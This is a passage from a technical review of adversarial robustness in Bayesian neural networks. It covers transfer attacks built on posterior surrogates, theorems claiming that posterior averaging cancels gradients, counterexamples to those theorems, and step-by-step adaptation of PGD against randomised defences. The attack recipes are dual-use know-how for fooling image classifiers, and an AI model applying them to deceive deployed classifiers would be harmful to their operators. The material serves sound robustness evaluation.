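The most direct evidence against the premise comes from attackers who use Bayesian networks themselves. In Gubri and colleagues' scenario, the target is one ordinary network. The attacker knows its architecture, training data and weight decay (a setting that corresponds to the prior), but not its weights, and cannot query it. Training involves chance, in the initial weights and in the order of the data, so from the attacker's side the target's weights are a random variable. Gubri and colleagues argue that this variable roughly follows the posterior, which they support with earlier experiments on ordinary training and admit nobody has proved. The best perturbation is then

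$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\; p(y \mid x+\delta, w)$$

An attacker who wants to fool one unknown ordinary network minimises the posterior predictive probability of the true label, which is the same problem as fooling a Bayesian network that averages its draws. If averaging over the posterior made useful perturbations hard to find, this attack would fail.

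Gubri and colleagues drew their surrogates with cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that takes little computation. It repeatedly raises the learning rate to move to a new region of weight space, then lowers it, adds noise and collects a few networks. One run of 225 passes over the training data produced fifteen draws, and an attack built on them fooled the unseen ResNet-50 on 90.8% of photographs. Gubri and colleagues would expect the same rate from between four and five separately trained networks. The attack used one draw per step, so it took no more computation than an attack on a single network.

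The paper's body reports training compute of 2.36 exaflops (billions of billions of operations), against 5.92 for an equally effective ensemble. Its abstract reports a larger saving, 2.4 against 11.6, which is hard to reconcile with the number of training passes. The abstract's best gain, 83.2 percentage points, also calls for caution. Gubri and colleagues suggest that their largest improvements arose partly because vanished gradients on the ordinary surrogates made the baseline attack unusually weak.

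Bayesian surrogates also improved attacks on architectures that were not among the surrogates. The attack fooled EfficientNet-B0 on 49.7% of photographs when it used one ordinary surrogate from each of four other architectures, and on 79.4% when it used a Bayesian surrogate for each of the four with the same number of training passes.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, start from something simpler. They take one trained network and add random Gaussian noise to its weights, with fresh noise at every step of the attack. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a budget of 4/255, the average success rate against six other architectures developed as follows:

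| Surrogate | Average success on six unseen architectures |
|---|---|
| One network | 43.1% |
| The same network with noise on its weights | 57.4% |
| After fine-tuning so that nearby weights also fit the data | 79.0% |
| After also fitting the Gaussian to the path of training | 83.4% |

The second row shows the effect of averaging alone. Noise gives the attacker no new information about the targets, but it still adds 14 percentage points. The later gains have more than one cause, because fine-tuning changes both the network at the centre of the distribution and the spread around it. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255, the full method raised the average success rate against ten unseen architectures from 27.7% to 91.3%. Li and colleagues also found that attacks transferred better when they used more surrogate draws.

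Their attack succeeded much less often against some targets. Its success rate was 22% to 44% against four vision transformers, which process images quite differently from the convolutional networks above, and 11% to 67% against four adversarially trained networks. Against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, it improved on the plain attack by less than two percentage points. The low success rates against some adversarially trained networks fit Ilyas and colleagues' account, since adversarial training makes a network rely less on fragile features, which leaves the attacker less to exploit. All these experiments use image classifiers, and Gubri and colleagues caution that other domains may need their own study.

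### Why averaging helps both sides

In the example with 784 pixels, averaging cancelled the peculiarities of single draws for the attacker as well as the defender. A little algebra extends this to the gradients of any family. Write the input gradient of draw $i$ as $g_i = s + r_i$, where $s$ is the family's average gradient and $r_i$ is what is peculiar to that draw. The peculiar parts average to zero over the family. Averaging the gradients of $M$ draws gives

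$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i = s + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i$$

If the peculiar parts are independent and have a mean squared length of $\tau^2$, the leftover term has a mean squared length of $\tau^2/M$. Suppose $\tau$ is three times the length of $s$. In an image with many pixels, the gradient from one draw then has a cosine similarity of about 0.32 with $s$, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Averaging ten draws raises the similarity to about 0.73, and averaging a hundred raises it to about 0.96.

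When a defender averages the networks' scores, the gradient of the averaged score is also $s$, so the defended model still responds to the direction that the attacker recovers from a sample of draws. Averaging probabilities weights the draws differently, but the argument is similar.

When draws differ greatly, $\tau$ rises and the attacker needs more draws, but the defence protects against an attacker who has plenty of them only if $s$ itself is small. Bortolussi and colleagues in effect claim that $s$ vanishes under certain conditions. That looks doubtful for ordinary image classifiers, because in the transfer results the perturbations that work best on a new network are those that follow an average over many networks.

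### How different posterior draws are

The figures for separately trained networks may make a Bayesian defence look stronger than it is, because its sampled networks often come from around a single solution. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared the predictions of networks trained from separate random starting points with those of variants generated around a single trained network. They generated the variants in four ways: by dropout, by stepping in random directions, by sampling each weight from its own Gaussian, and by sampling from a Gaussian confined to a few directions of weight space.

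One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each network's predicted probabilities with the group's average and is zero when all the networks agree. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the divergence among groups of five on photographs of house numbers, a kind of image the networks had never seen:

| Where the five networks came from | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
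| Random directions around one trained network | 0.155 |
| Different moments of one training run | 0.153 |
| A Gaussian confined to five directions | 0.087 |
| A separate Gaussian for each weight | 0.034 |

The last row has the same form as the variational posterior of Blundell and colleagues, and its draws disagree about a tenth as much as separately trained networks do. Fort and colleagues estimated those Gaussians from the final part of training rather than by variational inference, so the evidence about variational posteriors is indirect. Dropout variants also fell short of separate training when the comparison took accuracy into account, and the gap widened on harder datasets with stronger networks. Even the cyclical sampler, which is meant to visit several regions, produced less varied networks than separate runs did. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026),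 a survey, still gives this lower variety as the reason deep ensembles outperform posteriors fitted around one solution.

Fort and colleagues did not run attacks, though, and networks that disagree on ordinary or unfamiliar images may still share adversarial weaknesses. Separately trained networks varied the most in their tests, yet a common perturbation fooled networks of that kind on 98% of Gubri and colleagues' photographs. Draws that are more similar to each other should, if anything, be easier to fool together.

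Gubri and colleagues' comparison of surrogates partly supports this. On ImageNet, attacks made on surrogates drawn from around one solution transferred less well to a separately trained target than attacks made on surrogates from several regions, which suggests that neighbouring draws share weaknesses beyond those common to all networks. The pattern was less clear on CIFAR-10, where, with enough training, one method that stays near a single solution overtook the samplers that visit several regions.

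### Forcing the members to differ

If independent training does not produce different weaknesses, a designer can try to build the differences in. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried this in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). Their defence combines several views inside a single network instead of sampling weights, and it is not Bayesian. It stacks noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and attaches a classifier to each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax then rescales the classifiers' scores and takes the third-highest score for each class, so one or two fooled layers cannot push a wrong class to the top by themselves.

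Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and attacked it with a budget of 8/255. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs, as they strengthened the attack:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
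|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, a standard ready-made suite | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that takes a plain mean of the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The defence had benefited from gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the model looks robust because the attacker's gradients are useless for finding them. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found a spiky surface that became much smoother when they held the random noise fixed. They also tested the original attack on a version of the network they had altered so that every input had an adversarial example nearby. The attack found only 60% of these examples.

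Transfer lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than any other step after AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain mean, computed perturbations on that easier-to-attack model, and applied them to the original defence. CrossMax had hidden the layers' shared weaknesses from the attacker's gradient without removing them.

Zhang and colleagues' own first version erred in the other direction, because a bug allowed perturbations up to ten times larger than the budget. Fort discovered the bug. The figures above come from the corrected attack, which Zhang and colleagues checked with a separate program that reads the finished images from disk and tests them against the original defence.

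## The theory that posterior averaging cancels the attacker's gradient

A Bayesian network can resist an attacker who has many posterior draws only if the part of the gradient those draws share is close to zero. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, 2020) argued that this shared part is exactly zero for very wide Bayesian networks trained on unlimited data. Bortolussi and colleagues, the same six researchers, extended the argument in 2022 and published the final version in April 2025. Their central result holds for ordinary fully connected networks, but it covers a narrow case, and an attacker can get round it in several ways.

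### The data surface

Real images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, most of which look like static. Researchers call this part the data manifold. From any image on the manifold, some directions run along it towards other plausible images, and the rest point off it. For example, if a corner pixel is black in every MNIST digit, brightening it moves the image off the manifold.

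Suppose a network has zero loss everywhere on the surface. Because the loss is constant along the surface, any gradient must be perpendicular to it. If the data filled every dimension around an image, no direction would lead off the surface, so the gradient would be zero and a gradient attack would have no direction to follow. Carbone and colleagues conclude that a perfectly trained network is vulnerable to gradient attacks only where the data occupy fewer dimensions than the input has. To justify assuming zero loss, they cite proofs that very wide networks reach it with unlimited training data.

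If the loss is exactly zero, its gradient is zero in every direction, even for a single network, because a smooth loss that cannot go below zero is at its minimum there. Assuming exactly zero loss is therefore stronger than the argument is meant to be. With cross-entropy, the size of the loss gradient is $(1-p)$ times that of the logit's gradient, where $p$ is the probability of the true label, so it shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. The logit may still change steeply off the surface, which makes the network fragile. Bortolussi and colleagues avoid this problem by proving their main theorem for the network's output instead of its loss.

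### A partner with the opposite gradient

Training data determine the function's values on the surface but not its slope in directions that leave the surface. Suppose every training point has $x_2 = 0$ and the correct output is $x_1$. The functions $x_1 + 5x_2$ and $x_1 - 5x_2$ both fit the data perfectly, and an attacker can exploit either by changing $x_2$. Their average is $x_1$, which does not depend on $x_2$.

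Carbone and colleagues generalise this to curved surfaces. Given a network with zero loss and an image to attack, they add a small local function to the network that is zero on the surface and reverses the network's slope in directions off it. A wide enough network can represent the sum, so another setting of the weights has the same loss and the opposite off-surface gradient. Bortolussi and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a standard result in geometry, that a smooth function on a surface extends into the surrounding space with any chosen off-surface slope. An infinitely wide network can match the values and slopes of the extension.

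Giving every network a partner is not enough to make the average zero. The networks with a given slope must also have the same total posterior probability as those with the opposite slope. Carbone and colleagues argued that an uninformative prior ensures this, because networks that fit the data equally well then have equal posterior density. But this is the density at a single setting of the weights, and more settings could produce one slope than the other. The partner network may also change from one attacked image to the next. In the later paper, the researchers say they had only conjectured the zero average in 2020, and they stress that averaging over an arbitrary distribution would not produce it.

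### The proof for Gaussian processes

The later paper fills the gap with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian. Its kernel $K(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. If the weights of a network have independent Gaussian priors, the distribution of the functions it computes approaches a Gaussian process as its layers grow wider. This is useful because, for regression, the posterior average of a Gaussian process has an exact formula. With training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, targets $y$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, it is

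$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i K(x, x_i), \qquad \alpha = (\mathbf{K} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y$$

where $\mathbf{K}$ is the table of kernel values between training inputs. The coefficients $\alpha_i$ do not depend on $x$.

Now assume that the data surface is a linear subspace, meaning a flat surface through the origin. Let $v$ be a direction perpendicular to it, so that $v \cdot x = 0$ for every $x$ on the surface. For a fully connected network, the kernel depends on its two inputs only through their dot products:

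$$K(x, x') = g(x \cdot x,\; x \cdot x',\; x' \cdot x')$$

By the chain rule, the slope of $K(x, x_i)$ in the direction $v$ is

$$v \cdot \nabla_x K(x, x_i) = 2\,(v \cdot x)\, D_1 g + (v \cdot x_i)\, D_2 g$$

where $D_1 g$ and $D_2 g$ are the derivatives of $g$ with respect to its first and second arguments. Both dot products are zero, because $x$ and $x_i$ lie on the surface. Every term in the sum for $m(x)$ therefore has zero slope, and so does $m$. This holds for any number of training points. Bortolussi and colleagues extend it to classification, where the average logit has the same form with different coefficients.

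The result applies only to the average off-surface gradient. The researchers point out that the gradient's variance generally does not vanish, so single networks drawn from the posterior remain vulnerable. They also say that the theorem covers convolutional networks, but this looks doubtful. A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position, so a pixel that was black in every training image is still multiplied by weights that the network learned from other parts of the image. If the network then sums its responses over positions, the average gradient at that pixel need not be zero.

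### The same cancellation in a finite network

When the data lie on a flat surface, a symmetry argument shows that the cancellation also holds for fully connected networks of finite width. Suppose a network has two inputs and every training point satisfies $x_1 = x_2$. Swapping the first-layer weights attached to the two inputs leaves the output at every training point unchanged, so the likelihood is unchanged. If the prior treats the two inputs alike, the prior density is also unchanged, and so is the posterior density. On the line $x_1 = x_2$, the swap exchanges the slopes with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$. This reverses the gradient component perpendicular to the line, so the two networks' perpendicular components cancel in the posterior average.

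Every network therefore has a partner with equal posterior density and the opposite off-surface gradient, and the swap pairs them one to one without stretching any region of weight space. This gives the equal probabilities that the 2020 argument lacked. For any flat surface, the swap reverses the part of each first-layer weight vector that is perpendicular to the surface, which leaves Gaussian priors with equal variances unchanged.

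The argument also holds without Bayes' rule. Ordinary training from a swapped starting point ends at the swapped network. If the random starting weights also treat the inputs alike, an average over many separately trained networks has the same zero off-surface gradient. A large deep ensemble should therefore show the same cancellation as a Bayesian posterior.

### The synthetic test

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the theorem on a problem with a known data surface. The inputs were points on the line $x_1 = x_2$ in the plane, and the target was $0.2x_1^2 - x_1$. They trained networks with one hidden layer, either by HMC or in the ordinary way, until the expected loss was below 0.02. They then measured the gradient at 70 points on the line. The table gives the average off-surface gradient, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise that the Bayesian model assumes in the targets:

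| Training | 16 neurons | 64 neurons | 512 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, $\sigma = 0.4$ | 0.0556 | 0.0613 | 0.0132 |
| HMC, $\sigma = 0.25$ | 0.0976 | 0.0702 | 0.0359 |
| HMC, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 0.1127 | 0.0539 | 0.0479 |
| Ordinary | 0.4337 | 0.2612 | 0.1234 |

With $\sigma = 0.4$, the HMC-averaged gradient was about eight times smaller than the ordinary network's at 16 neurons and nine times smaller at 512. With $\sigma = 0.1$, it was only 2.6 times smaller at 512 neurons. Bortolussi and colleagues attribute this to the narrower posterior that a smaller $\sigma$ produces. They also suggest that the limit may partly benefit ordinary networks, which improved with width too.

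The test supports the predicted cancellation, but it does not isolate the effect of Bayesian inference, because it compares an average of many networks with a single ordinarily trained network. An average of separately trained networks would have been a fairer comparison. The role of width is also uncertain. By the swapping argument, the exact posterior average of the gradient is zero even at 16 neurons if the prior treats the two inputs alike, so the remaining gradient probably comes from imperfect sampling.

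The gradient along the line hardly changed with width. It averaged about 1.20 for the 512-neuron HMC network with $\sigma = 0.4$, roughly 90 times its off-surface gradient. This is correct behaviour in this problem, since the target changes along the line, but the averaged model still has a gradient that an attacker can follow.

### How far the authors extend the claim

Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is "never realised in practice" and that no rigorous test shows how close a given network is to it. They still expect considerable protection when a network is accurate and flexible. Their evidence includes a small two-dimensional problem with two crescent-shaped classes, where the average gradient shrank as they added neurons and training points.

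The theorem also assumes the true posterior, not an approximation to it. The researchers say other distributions probably cancel the gradient too, so variational inference may also help, but they offer no guarantee. They expect the bootstrap, which trains each network on a random resample of the data, to fail because it adds variety only along the surface. That would be true if resampling were the only source of variety, but networks that also start from different random weights differ off the surface too, as the swapping argument shows.

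Both papers also report experiments on images to support the theory. Feng and colleagues re-examined those experiments. They do not dispute the theory in the infinite limit, but they doubt that it explains what happens in practice.

### Flat and curved surfaces

The proof requires only that the training images and the attacked image lie in the same linear subspace. In practice, it covers attacks along directions in which no training image varies, such as the brightness of a pixel that is always black.

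Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, measured how close common datasets come to being flat. On MNIST, 86 of the 784 possible directions account for 90% of the variance and 153 account for 95%. On CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, the figures are 98 and 216. Both datasets are therefore nearly flat, but not exactly, because they still vary a little in the other directions. Real images also lie on a curved surface that fills only part of the subspace containing them. An attacker can move off that surface while staying inside the subspace, and the proof does not cover such moves.

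The theorem does not cover most of the weaknesses that Ilyas and colleagues described. A feature can help predict the label only if it varies across the training images. Predictive but fragile features must therefore depend on directions in which those images vary, and the theorem does not limit the size of gradients in those directions.

Bortolussi and colleagues suggest that the cancellation should hold approximately on curved surfaces, because with many kernels only nearby training points affect a prediction, and a curved surface looks flat close up. A simple test uses training points that densely cover a circle of radius 1, with every target equal to 1. The kernel is $\exp(-\|x - x'\|^2 / 2\ell^2)$, where $\ell$ sets how far a training point's influence extends. The average prediction then has an outward slope of −0.55 when $\ell = 1$ and −0.51 when $\ell = 0.2$. As $\ell$ shrinks further,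 the slope approaches −0.5 instead of zero. Single draws have much steeper slopes, typically around 5 when $\ell = 0.2$, so averaging cancels most of the gradient. The remainder is the same for every large sample of draws, and an attacker can use it.

### One step off the surface

The theorem gives the slope at points on the surface, but an attack also evaluates the model at other points. PGD normally starts from a random point in the epsilon-ball, which is almost never on the surface. Even FGSM can leave the surface, because taking the sign of each component changes the gradient's direction.

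How much this matters depends on the kernel. If the surface is flat and the kernel is the one used for the circle, moving a distance $t$ off the surface multiplies the average prediction by $\exp(-t^2/2\ell^2)$, which shrinks it but never changes its sign. If the sign decides the class, off-surface moves alone can't change the class, which is stronger protection than the theorem guarantees.

Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, can behave differently. Consider an infinitely wide Bayesian network with one hidden layer of such units and no bias terms. Its kernel, up to a constant factor, is

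$$K(x, x') = \frac{\|x\|\,\|x'\|}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs. Give it 601 input features and two noise-free training points. The first feature is 1 in one point, with target 1, and −1 in the other, with target −3. The other 600 features are always zero. At the first training point, moving a distance $t$ off the surface changes the average prediction to

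$$m(t) = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\,(t - \arctan t)$$

The attacker can spread the move evenly over the 600 unused features:

| Change to each unused feature | Distance $t$ | Average prediction | Slope at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.98 | −0.13 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 0.86 | −0.32 |
| 0.08 | 2 | 0.43 | −0.51 |
| 0.12 | 3 | −0.11 | −0.57 |
| 0.30 | 7.3 | −2.76 | −0.62 |

The slope at $t = 0$ is exactly zero, as the theorem requires. With a budget of 0.3 per feature, FGSM lowers the prediction to 0.7, because the gradient there is nonzero only in the first feature, so the model looks robust. An attacker who first moves slightly off the surface finds a gradient in all 600 unused features and can follow it until the prediction changes sign. A random start alone is enough to change the sign, because uniform noise of up to 0.3 per feature has a typical length of about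 4.2, at which the prediction is already negative.

This attack works only if the two targets differ in size. With targets of 1 and −1, the prediction would stay at 1 however far the attacker moved off the surface. The example shows that a zero average gradient on the surface does not guarantee robustness nearby, even when every assumption of the theorem holds.

### Small gradients and different gradients

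Outside the ideal case, the average gradient may be small without being zero. FGSM and the usual form of PGD use only the sign of each component, so the gradient's size does not affect them. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that FGSM could still produce effective attacks if the components become tiny but their signs still carry information.

A shrinking gradient is therefore also weak evidence that averaging cancels the attacker's gradient. Both papers plot the average gradient on images and find that it gets smaller as the number of draws rises. Any average of differing vectors does this, because the parts specific to each draw cancel. The smaller gradient is more useful to the attacker, since what remains points closer to the direction the draws share. To support the theory, an experiment would have to show that the shared part vanishes too.

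Attackers can also choose which gradient to compute. The theorem concerns the average gradient of the output. Bortolussi and colleagues describe an attack that computes the loss gradient for each network drawn from the posterior, then averages these gradients. Feng and colleagues point out that the stronger attack averages the predictions first, then computes the gradient of the loss. These gradients can differ even in sign.

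Suppose one draw gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. In some direction, the first draw's logit falls by 5 per unit of distance and the second's rises by 1. The first draw's loss then rises at a rate of 0.5 and the second's falls at 0.5, so the average loss gradient is zero in that direction. But the averaged probability, which starts at 0.7, falls at a rate of 0.1. An experimenter who averaged the loss gradients would find no slope in this direction, while an attacker who used the gradient of the averaged prediction would find that moving this way lowers the true label's probability. In the flat, symmetric case, all of these gradients vanish together because paired draws agree on the probability and have opposite slopes. Elsewhere, a zero in one gradient is little evidence that the others are zero.

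### A single function with the same immunity

For regression, one can obtain the Gaussian process average without a family of functions. Kernel ridge regression is a standard method that looks for one function $h$ which fits the data while staying smooth:

$$\min_h \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(y_i - h(x_i)\big)^2 + \sigma^2 \|h\|_K^2$$

The norm $\|h\|_K$ measures how complicated $h$ is by the standard of the kernel. Any part of $h$ that has no effect at the training points only adds to the penalty, so the best function has the form $h(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j K(x, x_j)$. Substituting this gives

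$$\min_\alpha \; \|y - \mathbf{K}\alpha\|^2 + \sigma^2 \alpha^\top \mathbf{K} \alpha$$

Setting the derivative to zero leads to

$$\mathbf{K}\big((\mathbf{K} + \sigma^2 I)\alpha - y\big) = 0, \qquad \text{which}\quad \alpha = (\mathbf{K} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y \quad \text{solves}$$

These are the coefficients of the Gaussian process average, so the two functions are identical. The kernel proof applies unchanged to kernel ridge regression, which uses no posterior or sampling. The distribution over functions adds an estimate of uncertainty, but the zero off-surface gradient is a property of the average, which is a single deterministic function. For classification, the average logit is also a fixed sum of kernel terms, with coefficients that depend on the training labels.

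A defender can reduce off-surface gradients in a single ordinary network too. Melamed and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on data in a linear subspace. Each training step changes a first-layer weight vector by a combination of training inputs, so it never touches the part of the vector that points off the subspace. That part keeps its random starting value throughout training. With standard starting weights and trained first-layer weights only, they prove that, with high probability, the off-surface gradient of the output has a length of at least

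$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

Here $k$ of the $m$ hidden units are active, and $\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions are off the subspace. If half the units are active and the data occupy half the dimensions, the bound is about 0.35 however large $d$ is. Under further conditions, including many more dimensions off the subspace than hidden units, they also prove that a small perturbation off the subspace changes the predicted class, and that the same direction works for many inputs.

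Starting from smaller random weights reduces this leftover part, and a penalty on large weights shrinks it during training. Melamed and colleagues show that either change can make the network more robust to off-surface perturbations. Both methods make the weights themselves small instead of relying on random weights to cancel, as a Bayesian average does.

### When leftover weights make averaging worse

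Leaving those weights random can also do harm. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) studies inputs that differ from the training data through noise, blur or a change of source. If an input pixel is zero in every training image, its first-layer weights never affect the likelihood. Their posterior is then the same as their prior, provided their priors are independent of the other weights, so each draw from the posterior gives that pixel random weights. In the maximum a posteriori (MAP) network, which uses the single most probable setting of the weights, these weights are zero if the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero.

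The researchers prove a more general version for any linear combination of inputs that is constant across the training data. The same fact makes the average gradient vanish on a flat surface, since a random weight is as likely to be positive as negative. But averaging over random weights is not the same as ignoring the input. In the example with 600 unused features, the Bayesian average changes sign, whereas a single network that fitted the same two points and gave those features zero weight would keep its prediction at 1 under any off-surface change.

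To test the prediction on MNIST, Izmailov and colleagues added Gaussian noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The accuracy of the HMC average fell, while the MAP network was very robust. With noise along the 50 directions of greatest variance, the two were about equally robust. On CIFAR-10 images with the strongest level of pixelation, a 20-layer HMC network scored 44% and the MAP network 69%, although the HMC network was more than five percentage points better on clean images.

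These corruptions are generally much larger than adversarial perturbations, as the researchers note, and are not chosen to fool a model. The results therefore do not contradict the theorem about gradients at a point, but they undermine the expectation that a more accurate posterior is more robust off the data surface. In these tests HMC often did worse than a single network, whereas other studies had found that cruder approximations such as Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference perform well on shifted data. Izmailov and colleagues attribute the difference to the close connection between the cruder methods and MAP training.

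Their remedy is a prior that gives the first-layer weights little variance in directions where the data do not vary. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the prior is a Gaussian with covariance $a\Sigma + bI$, where $a$ sets the overall scale and $b$ is a small positive number. Each sampled network then barely responds to changes in those directions, so the model no longer depends on large random weights cancelling one another. The new prior improved accuracy on most of the corrupted datasets, especially those with added noise, although the Bayesian average was still less accurate than the MAP network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

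## How a white-box attacker targets a distribution of models

The theorems about infinitely wide networks do not show how much the gradients of networks drawn from a real posterior have in common. Researchers test this by attacking trained networks, and the result depends heavily on how well they adapt the attack to a distribution of models. Most mistakes in the attack make the model look more robust than it is. A white-box attacker can sample from the defender's distribution but does not know which networks the defender will draw.

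### The adapted attack

Against a defender who averages, the attacker changes PGD as follows.

1. Start from a random point in the epsilon-ball around the image.
2. Draw $n$ networks from the defender's distribution.
3. Run the current image through all of them and average their class probabilities.
4. Compute the loss of that average and backpropagate it to the pixels.
5. Take the usual PGD step with this gradient, including the projection and clipping.
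6. Discard the $n$ networks and return to step 2 until the steps run out.
7. Score the finished image on a new and larger set of draws.

With $p_w(x)$ again standing for the probability that network $w$ gives to the true label, and $L(p) = -\ln p$, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{w_i}(x^t)\Big)\Big)$$

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced expectation over transformation in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make physical objects that fool a classifier from any angle. A perturbation computed for one photograph often stops working when the camera moves, so they maximised the average log-probability of a chosen wrong class over random viewpoints, lighting and camera noise, drawing new samples at every step. A classifier labelled their 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.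 The method needs only a distribution to sample from, so an attacker can sample networks instead of viewpoints.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked randomised defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. One defence switched off random units at prediction time, much as Monte Carlo dropout does. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step computed from one random draw. An attack that took many steps, summing the gradients from ten draws at each, reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with perturbations of at most 0.031.

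A second defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers attacked a small fixed set of these transformations and reported 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to the fixed set. Their own attack optimised over the whole distribution of transformations and reduced accuracy to 0.0%. Someone attacking a Bayesian neural network with the same ten networks throughout would also risk overfitting to them, so step 6 discards them.

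### What to average

The attacker could also compute a separate loss for each draw and average the losses. The gradient of this average is the average of the individual gradients, so the attacker can average either one. The turtle attack and the attack by Bortolussi and colleagues work this way, whereas Feng and colleagues compute the loss of the averaged probabilities.

Suppose a defender averages three networks in a two-class problem, each network gives the true label 0.9, and the attacker has two perturbations to choose from:

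| Perturbation | Probabilities of the true label | Average loss | Loss of the average | Defender's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.000001, 0.9, 0.9 | 4.68 | 0.51 | Right |
| B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximises the average loss picks A and fails. The loss of a single network has no upper limit, so making one network confidently wrong can raise the average more than moving the input just past the decision boundaries of all three.

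The gradients show the same thing. Writing $p_i$ for the probability from draw $i$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L\Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i\Big) = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla_x L(p_i)$$

The loss of the average therefore weights each draw's gradient by its share of the total probability that the draws still give the correct class, so draws that the attacker has already fooled count for little. The average loss weights all the gradients equally. In a two-class problem, the size of $\nabla_x L(p_i)$ is $(1-p_i)$ times that of the logit's gradient. If one draw is at 0.99 and another at 0.01, and their logit gradients are of equal size, the draw that is already wrong contributes 99 times as much as the other to the gradient of the average loss. The two draws contribute equally to the gradient of the loss of the average.

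An attacker can average the losses of several sampled networks or take the loss of their averaged prediction. Däubener and Fischer (2022) point out in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* that the two attacks are the same when the loss is linear in the prediction, such as the gap between the scores of two fixed classes. With cross-entropy they differ, but averaging the losses is still much better than using one sampled network.

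*Comment on Adv-BNN* compared attacks using one draw and several draws per step on STL-10, a set of small colour photographs. Against a Bayesian network with adversarial training, an attack with one new draw per step left 37.6% accuracy at a budget of 0.035 and 21.1% at 0.07. Averaging the gradients over several draws at each step lowered accuracy to 30.3% and 8.6%. Both attacks ran for 150 steps, and running them for longer did not help. Using new draws at successive steps averages out some of the noise, but here it did not make up for having too few draws per step. Keeping one draw for the whole attack is weaker still, because the attacker optimises against the peculiarities of a single network.

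### How many draws

The attacker computes the perturbation on one set of draws and the defender classifies it with another. Däubener and Fischer work out what this costs the attacker when each network's scores are linear in the input. Let $m$ be the margin by which the true class leads on the defender's draws, $g$ the direction that reduces this margin fastest (with length equal to the rate), and $\varphi$ the angle between $g$ and the perturbation. The perturbation fails exactly when it is shorter than

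$$r = \frac{m}{\|g\|\cos\varphi}$$

If the angle is 90° or more, no perturbation in that direction succeeds, however long it is.

The earlier split of each draw's gradient into a shared part $s$ and a peculiar part, with mean squared length $\tau^2$, turns this into an estimate. In an image with many pixels, the peculiar parts of two independent sets of draws are nearly perpendicular. An attacker who takes one step based on $n$ draws then needs a perturbation of length

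$$r \approx \frac{m}{\|s\|}\sqrt{1 + \frac{\tau^2}{n\|s\|^2}}$$

If $\tau$ is three times the length of $s$, an attacker who uses one draw needs a perturbation 3.2 times as long as the ideal one. Ten draws reduce the factor to 1.38 and a hundred to 1.04, but no finite number brings it to exactly 1. The number of draws the defender averages does not appear in the formula, because averaging more draws shortens $g$ but also narrows the angle, and the two effects cancel. Däubener and Fischer also report from their experiments that more attack draws make the attack stronger without removing all the randomness, and that the number of draws at prediction time does not affect robustness.

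Feng and colleagues sampled 10 models for each attack step and 100 to score the result, and found that the attack did not need more than 10. Over 40 steps, this takes 400 gradient computations per image, compared with 40 when using one model per step. Scoring with 100 models makes the measurement more reliable. If the true label's probability has a standard deviation of 0.3 across models, an average over 10 models is typically off by about 0.09, and an average over 100 by 0.03.

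Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence taking ten seconds to break is no more robust than one taking one second, so the extra computation needed to attack a distribution of models does not count as robustness. If an attack using ten draws fails, an experimenter should try a hundred before crediting the defence.

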